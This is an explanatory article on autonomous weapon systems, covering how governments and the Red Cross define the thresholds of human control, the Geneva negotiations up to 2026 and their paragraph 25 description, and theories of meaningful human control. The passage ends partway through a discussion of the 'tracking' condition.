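# Thresholds of human control over autonomous weapons, and doctrines of strategic restraint

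## Autonomous weapons, human control and strategic restraint: the background

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used crude versions for more than a century, and governments have discussed the newer ones since 2014. Governments disagree mostly about where to set the threshold, meaning the degree of machine independence beyond which a state says that nobody may build or use a weapon, or that the weapon needs special approval. Some governments have also announced broader limits on their own use of force, known as strategic restraint doctrines, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The two subjects are connected because a government can keep a promise of restraint only while it controls its own weapons.

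### Weapons that already select their own targets

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the mechanism that all these weapons share. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match its target profile, the set of characteristics that makes it treat something as a target. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. The mechanism does not require artificial intelligence.

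A naval contact mine is the simplest case. The crew that lays it chooses the stretch of water, and after that any ship that touches the mine sets it off, whether a warship or a ferry. States agreed to limits on these mines in 1907, including a requirement that certain mines become harmless once their user loses control of them.

The Phalanx, an American gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles, uses a narrower target profile. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the gun's control system checks whether a detected object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. The land version fires only at incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also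 fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. The Patriot, a longer-range American missile system, applies the same principle to defend a wider area. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

Israel's Harpy, by contrast, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its operators program an area or a route before launch. On arrival it turns on a seeker that detects radar emissions, then dives on a radar it finds, without anyone approving that particular target. In 2017 SIPRI could identify only four loitering weapons in service that were able to do all of this alone, all of them Israeli. A person steered most of the others by remote control. That count predates the mass use of such weapons in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide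 to numbers today.

The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now using autonomous weapons against new kinds of targets and in more kinds of places.

### Critical functions and the loop

Many weapons steer themselves but are not autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2016) distinguished autonomous weapons by their autonomy in the critical functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. By that test, a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the pilot is not an autonomous weapon, even if its guidance is sophisticated.

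The usual terms for the human's role refer to a "loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon applies force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input after activation.

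These labels describe modes of operation, and one machine can have several. The Patriot has an in-the-loop mode, in which the operator must approve every launch, and an on-the-loop mode, in which it fires by itself within set parameters unless the operator aborts. SIPRI reports that the choice of mode depends on the kind of threat and how close it is.

Short reaction times can also make a label such as "human on the loop" meaningless. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, are an example. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres. A crew member may be able to switch the system off, but cannot judge any single shot. For this reason, Human Rights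 Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. States differ on which weapons count as autonomous, and some of their diplomatic disagreement is only about that definition.

### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that bear on every attack. The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Destroying one parked army lorry would not justify bringing down the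 occupied block of flats beside it. The rule of precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. This rule may require a commander to choose a missile that an operator can divert at the last moment over an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also obliges its parties to determine, before any fighting, whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A state that has approved a drone for attacking tanks, for example, would have to review it again if new software changed how the drone recognises a tank.

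International humanitarian law (IHL) relies on people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but a commander who uses an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reasons that the commander must therefore make every legal judgement when activating the weapon, and must be satisfied that any strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is running, would be lawful. That is feasible only if the area is small, the time is short and the type of target is unlikely to change its legal status. Warships meet this last condition because they remain military objectives, but people do not, because they can surrender in seconds.

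Part of this argument rests on a disputed definition of "attack". The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, and acknowledges that others disagree. If a whole mission counted as one attack, a commander could weigh its total advantage against its total harm, which is a looser test. The ICRC accepts that approach only for strikes with a common and limited purpose, such as disabling one air-defence network.

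The United States answered in a 2018 government paper, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that automated target identification and selection can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This may well be true of some weapons, and it would matter a great deal, but it does not fully address the ICRC's concern about who is in a position to judge an attack before it happens. The American claim is about results, so someone could accept both.

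### Four kinds of restraint doctrine

A strategic restraint doctrine is a declared policy by which a state limits when, how or with what weapons it will use force, though it is able to exceed those limits. The state must have this ability because leaving unused a weapon it lacks is not restraint. The policy must be declared because rivals cannot rely on a limit that a government keeps secret.

These doctrines differ in what the state gives up. Some limit first use. China, for instance, has pledged since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy attacks it with them first. Others limit delegation, which means giving a machine advance authority to use force under set conditions. An example is a promise that only a human will ever order a nuclear launch. A third group limits deployment by keeping a weapon out of the field or out of certain places. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit blinding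 lasers before armies had made wide use of them. The last group concerns restraint in a crisis, when a government absorbs a provocation or responds with less force than it has available. When a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy put off the reprisal his advisers had expected. That was one man's decision rather than a doctrine, but policies of this kind are meant to make such decisions possible.

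A threshold of human control can itself be an act of strategic restraint. Germany, Britain and the United States all began work on loitering weapons that could attack without human approval, but none of the programmes got beyond research and development. SIPRI names controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, alongside technical problems and cost, and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. How much of this was restraint is unclear, since cost and technical problems might have ended some of the programmes anyway. Whatever restraint there was did little to keep the technology from spreading, because Israel went on to export the Harpy to numerous countries. American officials have since said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, which makes any American restraint conditional.

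Autonomy can also matter less directly, by making other promises harder or easier to keep. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that leaders who no longer risk their own soldiers' lives will find it easier to resort to force. The argument is plausible, but the organisation offered no data for it, and it applies just as well to remotely controlled drones. Speed is a problem more particular to autonomy, because a weapon set to return fire at once leaves a president no time to decide against it. On the other hand, a government that loses an uncrewed aircraft has no dead crew to avenge, and may be more willing to let the matter drop.

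### The debate from 2012 to 2023

The public debate dates from November 2012, when *Losing Humanity* called for a pre-emptive treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons. On 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the operators did not intend to hit. Human Rights Watch's *US Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) described the directive as the first policy announcement by any country on such weapons and said it required a human in the loop for the time being. The second description was wrong, or at least is out of date. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit developing or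 using these weapons.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria in May. In November, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following spring. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and mines.

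Three informal meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Its main product from these years is a set of guiding principles, ten from 2018 and an eleventh from 2019. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises them as stating that IHL continues to apply to these weapons, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use, and that risk assessment should be part of design and testing. The eleventh principle holds that the interaction between human and machine should ensure compliance with international law, but it does not mention human control. *CCW Report Vol. 7, No. 7*, an account of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any reference to human control.

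The CCW's members endorsed all eleven principles in November 2019, in the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). The Arms Control Association reported that members at the same meeting could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument. The principles are not binding and mostly restate existing law, but they gave every later draft a starting point that the major military powers had already accepted.

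The pace is slow mainly because the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traced the practice to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later conferences took this as a precedent. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that it had created no rule and that the parties were free to choose another procedure, but the parties have kept to consensus, and the GGE's 2019 mandate expressly requires it.

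The argument for consensus is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted, and that it keeps the countries with the largest arsenals in the negotiations. Rosert grants both points but would still move to a two-thirds majority, because consensus gives each member a veto. When consensus failed on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated bans outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. The mine ban had 164 parties by 2021, more than the CCW itself, although the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Majority voting would have the same limit, since a protocol binds only the states that join it.

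The veto shaped the next few years of talks. The GGE finished its 2020 session without an agreed report, and a few countries prevented progress on autonomous weapons at the 2021 review conference, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, complained that Russia alone had overridden the great majority. A year later, a Russian objection to the rules of procedure took up more than a day of the annual meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. All three sources are campaigners who want a treaty, but their accounts of how the blocking worked agree.

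The United States meanwhile pursued a voluntary approach. It revised its directive in January 2023, and in November it issued a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Also in November 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE a new task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty agree to the same work, with 2026 as the target date. The 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

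## Which weapons each state rules out

Most governments in the Geneva talks say they oppose some kind of autonomous weapon, but they define the term differently. A government that defines an autonomous weapon as a machine beyond all human control can promise never to build one and still keep every weapon it owns. The same promise would require it to give up a good deal if the term covered any weapon able to select its own target. Each government also has to choose a rule for the weapons its definition covers. The United States, for example, has one of the broadest definitions but does not prohibit any weapon simply for meeting it.

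### China and Russia

China gave the GGE a list of five features in a 2018 position paper, and used the list again in a 2022 working paper to describe what it calls "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Such a weapon:

1. carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill;
2. works without human intervention or control through the whole of its task;
3. leaves people no way to stop it once it has started;
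4. kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target;
5. learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. Each feature therefore narrows the category, and the last two leave very few weapons in it. The fourth limits a ban to indiscriminate weapons. Such a ban would add little to existing law, because IHL already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target. The fifth requires that a weapon develop beyond its designers' expectations, and no government has acknowledged fielding one that does.

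The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may have a high degree of autonomy, provided that people keep control of them, can suspend them at any time and use them in line with IHL. A weapon that attacks only radars but that nobody can recall fits neither class. It is not "unacceptable", because it is neither indiscriminate nor able to learn, but nobody can suspend it, so it is not "acceptable" either. This gap has some practical relevance for China, which bought the Harpy, an anti-radar weapon, from Israel in the 1990s.

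China narrowed its proposal in another way in April 2018, when its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but said the ban would not cover developing them. A state could comply with such a ban while storing finished weapons.

Russia's papers for the GGE describe a lethal autonomous weapons system as an unmanned technical device, other than ordnance, that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance means munitions such as bombs, shells and missiles. This exception is large because Russia could classify all loitering munitions, which are both vehicle and warhead, as ordnance. Russia has also argued that existing highly automated systems do not belong in a special category that needs urgent restriction.

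The definition has little effect on Russia's position, though, because Russia wants no new prohibition on the weapons that the definition covers. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He called human control important for compliance with IHL but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, so Russia accepts no threshold that another state could hold it to.

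### France and the United Kingdom

France says it will not develop or use fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that could set their own objectives, or could change their rules of engagement or the limits of their mission without a human validating the change. It keeps the right to build partially autonomous weapons, which may identify, select and engage targets by themselves, but only within a framework that a commander has set after assessing the situation. France accepts that states should regulate these weapons. Its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, drew the distinction between the two types in April 2021, and French diplomats then took it to the GGE.

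Whether France rules out a weapon therefore depends on who sets its mission, regardless of who picks the individual targets. A weapon that finds and destroys twenty vehicles on its own is permitted as long as a commander fixed the type of vehicle, the place and the time, and the weapon cannot change them.

Several European states have supported the same structure, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Switzerland's delegate described it to the GGE in September 2026 as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The approach doesn't specify how many systems belong in each tier, so a state that would prohibit almost none can still say that it supports a ban.

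The United Kingdom used to set the highest threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. Its 2017 military doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. The doctrine called anything less "automated", including a machine that followed programmed rules to a predictable outcome, even if it struck many targets without approval. British ministers could therefore truthfully say that the country had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, since no machine of the time understood a commander's intent. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found the definition out of step with those of most other governments and asked ministers to change it.

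The government eventually dropped the definition without adopting another. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In December 2023, a second Lords committee recommended that the government adopt an operational definition. The government declined, partly arguing that a fixed definition would suit a fast-moving field badly. The new standard is better than the old one because it applies to machines that exist, but it is harder to check. An outsider cannot tell from a weapon's features whether Britain has ruled it out, because that depends on what ministers and commanders consider appropriate in the circumstances.

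### The United States and the Red Cross

US Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and only secondarily by the sophistication of the technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon system needs no further operator intervention after activation, whereas a semi-autonomous one, such as a "fire and forget" missile, engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

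The Congressional Research Service distinguishes fully autonomous weapons from human-supervised, or on-the-loop, ones. The directive's glossary classes supervised weapons as autonomous, so an override button does not exclude a weapon from the definition. The button may affect whether the weapon needs the senior review that the directive requires for some systems. That review is a condition for approval and does not ban any class of weapon.

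The ICRC uses almost the same definition, which covers mines as well as the latest drones, but reaches a very different conclusion. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) again proposed to prohibit systems "designed or used to target humans directly", and to restrict the rest to military objectives by nature. These are inherently military objects, such as tanks or air-defence radars. A lorry or a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it under the ICRC's rule.

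Of these thresholds, only the ICRC's depends mainly on what the weapon strikes. It would forbid a simple, well-understood device that fires at anyone who crosses a fence, but permit a far more capable machine that finds and attacks warships.

### Paragraph 25

The GGE needed a description that fitted all these positions, and it adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes the opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", and it must do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

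Three sub-paragraphs qualify the sentence. Sub-paragraph (a) concerns how far the people behind an attack have chosen its targets, (b) concerns uses that kill nobody, and (c) leaves states free to revise the description later. Paragraph 25 identifies the weapons to which the report's later paragraphs on prohibitions and human control apply, though it prohibits nothing by itself.

Hours before the adoption, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings on which the group had worked, according to a UN transcript. He explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or function. Nigeria supported the focus on capability on the opening day as clear and technology-neutral,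 UN records show.

A test based on a weapon's purpose would have been much easier to evade. A manufacturer could describe a weapon as an aid to human operators, and a government could then treat it as outside the rules even if it had a mode in which it attacked alone. Under a capability test, the ship version of the Phalanx seems to fall within paragraph 25 even when it shoots only at missiles, because it can also fire at crewed boats.

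#### A specific target or a class of targets

Almost every autonomous weapon attacks something that a person has described in advance, so the GGE had to decide how precise that description must be before the weapon stops counting as autonomous. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows why the word "select" does not settle this. In NATO doctrine, selecting a target means narrowing a pool of candidates in stages until commanders approve some of them for attack. If an operator picks a category and the machine finds a member of it, both take part in selecting the target. Sari concludes that a definition should be based on how the operator and the system divide the work.

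Under the chair's understanding of sub-paragraph (a), a system falls outside the description when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. A system still falls within the description if they give it only a category or class of targets and it determines which objects in that category or class to engage.

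Three days earlier, Norway's delegate had discussed some cases under a previous draft, according to the UN record of 1 September. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would be a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group, even if nobody had singled out each tank, because the tanks share a place and a time. Three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, so a weapon sent after them would still count as autonomous. The last case is the most debatable, since an operator has chosen each fighter. The chair's statement did not address it.

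According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, whether to add "identify" to "select and engage" was among the most debated questions of the September 2025 session. A weapon must perform every listed function to fall within the class, so each added function can exclude some weapons. If a system must identify as well as select targets, a state can argue that its operators did the identifying when they wrote the target profile. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) restored "identify" but closed most of this loophole by adding that a human operator setting the target parameters does not exclude a system. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair presented both changes to delegations in January 2026.

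#### "Lethal"

On 31 August the chair proposed describing the weapons as engaging a target "with lethal force". Israel and Greece supported him, and Greece called lethality a crucial element. Belgium objected that the phrase could leave out cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure without killing, and added that accepting the word "lethal" at all had been a major concession. Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on means and methods of warfare contain no test of lethality. An attack that burns down a hospital, for example, is unlawful even if everyone has left it. Switzerland offered "with force" as a compromise, which Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark could accept.

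The final wording requires that a system be capable of killing, as supporters of a lethality requirement wanted, but sub-paragraph (b) keeps the system within the description even when a particular use kills nobody. Japan had argued on 1 September that the two provisions, read together, would have this effect. The description still excludes weapons that could not kill anyone, such as a device that only jams a radio, but few of the weapons that worry governments are of that kind.

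#### The "moment" or "circumstances" of engagement

A harder dispute arose over the exclusion for targets that people have determined. Brazil wanted it to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement, and the chair's draft changed this to "the moment of engagement". The reason for adding a condition is that even a specific choice of target can become out of date. A commander may choose a particular lorry at noon, when it is carrying shells, and the weapon may reach it at four o'clock, when it is carrying wounded soldiers.

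China objected that weapons which a target sets off passively have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement beforehand. If the exclusion depended on that moment, China argued, the description would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. It proposed either saying that the moment "may also be taken into account" or deleting the reference.

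The argument is sound for some weapons but weak for the most familiar one, the ordinary contact mine. If a navy programs a mine to respond only to the sound of one particular warship, people have determined the specific target but not the time, so the extra condition would change the result. With a contact mine, nobody has determined which ship it will hit, so the exclusion would not cover it under either wording. China would have to argue that such a mine is not autonomous for some other reason, for example that a device that merely reacts to contact does not identify anything.

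Israel also wanted to delete the reference to the moment, because it believed a person has made the critical judgement once the target is settled. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances in advance, because the weather changes and the enemy moves, and suggested that personnel should take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. This was probably the most workable proposal, since it requires commanders to do only what they can. The understandings the chair read out on the last day concern who determined the targets and do not mention timing.

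#### Components "operating together"

The final text requires only that the weapon and its components operate together, whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". This change attracted the least argument during the negotiations but may have the widest effect. The chair held that the meaning was the same, which Sari doubts in his article for EJIL: Talk!. A launcher is functionally integrated with its missile because the missile cannot fly without it. In a modern network, one sensor may notice a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, and the combination may differ from one attack to the next. On a literal reading of the final text, a sensor could become part of an autonomous weapon because it can supply data to one, and might then need a legal review under Article 36.

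This matters for software that recommends targets to human officers, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. SIPRI observed that an earlier draft would not cover such decision-support systems. That should still be true when an officer accepts the recommendation and orders the strike. It is less clear when the software passes its result directly to a weapon, and Sari thinks it is uncertain whether the GGE intended to include that case.

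Governments also disagree about the paragraph's status. The chair called it a working characterization, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that it is descriptive and creates no legal obligation. States can therefore keep their national definitions, which may class a weapon as automated even if it is autonomous under the Geneva paragraph.

### One radar-hunting munition under eight definitions

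Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition to attack any air-defence radar within an area of 50 square kilometres over the next two hours. The crew has loaded the signals of several enemy radar types. The munition searches for those signals and dives on a radar that emits one, without anyone approving that particular radar. It resembles a Harpy, except that the crew can follow its flight over a data link and recall it until shortly before impact. The munition does not learn in flight and cannot change its area, time limit or list of signals.

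| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Acceptable, if its use complies with IHL | The crew can stop it, it attacks only radars, and it does not learn |
| Russia | Not a lethal autonomous weapons system | It is ordnance, and an operator supervises it |
| France | Partially autonomous, so permitted under regulation | It finds the radar alone but cannot alter the mission that a commander set |
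| United Kingdom, 2017 | Automated, not autonomous | It matches signals to a list and understands no one's intent |
| United Kingdom, since 2022 | Probably permitted | People fix the target type, area and time and can recall it, though ministers could judge this insufficient in some settings |
| United States | Autonomous, and permitted after any required review | It engages a radar that no operator selected, and the ability to recall it does not change that |
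| ICRC | Autonomous, and permitted within strict limits | It selects and strikes without human intervention, but an air-defence radar is military by nature |
| Paragraph 25 | A lethal autonomous weapons system | It can find and strike a radar alone, the strike can kill the radar's crew, and people chose only a class of targets |

These definitions differ on whether the munition belongs to the class of weapons that need special rules, but none of them leads to a ban on it. It belongs to that class under the American, ICRC and Geneva definitions, and under the French one in the weaker sense of partial autonomy.

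Removing the recall link would separate the positions further. The munition would no longer belong to China's acceptable class, but it would not enter the unacceptable one. Its status under the American definition and paragraph 25 would stay the same, because neither depends on recall. The ICRC would classify it as before but would have more reason to doubt that a commander could take adequate precautions.

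Suppose the crew has the recall link but has also located one radar battery, and sends the munition against that battery alone. Under the American definition, this looks like a semi-autonomous attack on a specific target group. Paragraph 25 would not cover it either, because the battery is a formation the personnel have identified. The munition and its software are the same in both missions, so the exclusion makes the legal description depend on how a crew uses the weapon each time. This is in some tension with the chair's emphasis on capability.

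If the crew instead programmed the munition to dive on soldiers, the ICRC's position would rule it out entirely. China's list would still not cover it, as long as the crew could call it back. It would fall into the same category as the radar-hunting version under both the American definition and paragraph 25, so any difference in treatment would have to come from other rules.

### The charge that narrow definitions ban only unwanted weapons

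Critics of the Chinese, French and older British definitions suspect that these governments have offered to give up only weapons that no army would want. Judged by the weapons already in service, the critics are right. A naval contact mine comes closest to China's unacceptable class. It can kill, it works without human control, it is indiscriminate, and many types cannot be stopped once deployed. But it does not learn, so it has only four of the five features that define the class. The Harpy, the Phalanx and the Patriot have fewer. None of them rewrites its own mission, as the French definition of full autonomy requires, or understands a commander's intent, as the older British definition requires.

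Defenders can answer that narrow weapons bans have had some effect before. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can keep their range-finders and other lasers. This is a purpose test of the kind the GGE rejected for paragraph 25. It still constrained the United States, which in 1995 cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been developing. Major military powers are also more likely to join a narrow ban than a broad one.

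A second answer is that states may come to want weapons that nobody wants today. Machine learning could make it useful to let a drone revise its list of targets mid-battle, especially once the enemy has jammed its link to the crew. France's line would forbid that. The GGE's December 2025 draft addressed the same danger with a measure against systems that significantly modify their own mission parameters, including through real-time learning. This answer is a weak defence of China's list, which would not cover a self-revising drone that its operators could still switch off, but a good defence of France's line.

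Bode et al. (2023) argue that, without a framework for global regulation, the way states use these weapons will keep shaping the norms of warfare and the quality of human control. Austria's delegate similarly warned at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. A narrow ban that took effect soon might limit this a little, but it would leave out nearly all current practice.

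The critics' charge is weakest when they consider only the weapons a state would ban. A broad ban would prohibit ship defences that even the ICRC would permit, so advocates of a broad definition usually propose regulating most of the weapons it covers rather than banning them. The rules for permitted weapons can then matter more than the ban. China's paper, for example, describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. If China accepted that condition as binding, it would have to give up any Harpy that its crews cannot recall, which is more than American policy requires of the United States.

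## What meaningful human control requires

China's condition that people must be able to suspend a weapon is one version of a broader demand that the weapons a state keeps remain under human control. Most governments accept the idea in some form, although several have resisted putting the words "human control" in an agreed text. In 2013 campaigners proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for each attack. Much of the later argument has been about how much understanding and influence this requires.

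### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaigning group Article 36, compared his pledge with the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine. In a 2011 note, the ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the control system could be shown to assess distinction and proportionality properly.

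The minister's pledge did not clearly rule this out. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and a government can call that control. Article 36 therefore added the word "meaningful" and attached three requirements to it. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2016) later added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time.

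The group wanted this control over each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, such as the vehicles in a column, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each call for a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. Other people soon dropped this part of the proposal. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in its 2014 paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that speakers were using the phrase without saying whether humans were supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions or the individual attack. A ship's crew controls an automatic gun in the sense that it can switch the gun off, but nobody controls which missile the gun shoots at next.

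In April 2016, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), described the weapons Human Rights Watch opposed as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That December, Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* was more specific, referring to control "over individual attacks". In both, the organisation defined the weapons it wanted to ban by their lack of meaningful human control, so a ban and a requirement of control amounted to the same demand.

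### How much information is enough

Meaningful control requires more than a human action, as Horowitz and Scharre (2015) show with an example in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets. The paper, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, then asks how much a person must know before the action counts as meaningful control.

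In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone can't be recalled after launch either. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to make the decision, but few people would say that the pilot has lost control. They concluded that a definition that most warfare in history fails to meet cannot show what is new about autonomy.

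They proposed three components instead. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, the weapon must be designed and tested, and operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

The argument from history counts against requiring full awareness, but it proves less than it may seem to. A stone or a shell lands roughly where someone aimed it within seconds or minutes, whereas a loitering munition may select a target two hours after launch from among objects its crew has never seen. An army can reasonably know less about the surroundings when it has fixed the point of impact than when it lets the weapon select the target.

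Horowitz and Scharre describe a disagreement among supporters of meaningful human control. Some regard it as a design principle that helps armies obey existing law. Others regard it as an additional rule, so that a weapon able to comply with every existing rule would still be unlawful if people lacked meaningful control over it. Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between these views, but the proposed standard adds little to existing IHL because it asks only for enough information to judge lawfulness.

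### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sought a definition that engineers could design for. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it can respond to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but be unable to do it. He is excused because his decision process does not respond to that reason. A woman who settles an important question by tossing a coin has no such excuse, because she chose to rely on the coin.

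Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the decision process beyond the mind to include the machine and the people who design and use it. Their two conditions for meaningful human control correspond to the two parts of the theory.

**Tracking** requires that the system respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is how the system would behave if circumstances were different. A system that passes would detect children at the target if and only if they were there, and would hold fire if their presence gave the responsible people a reason to.

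A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. The paper cites software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and did so well, by looking for snow in the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

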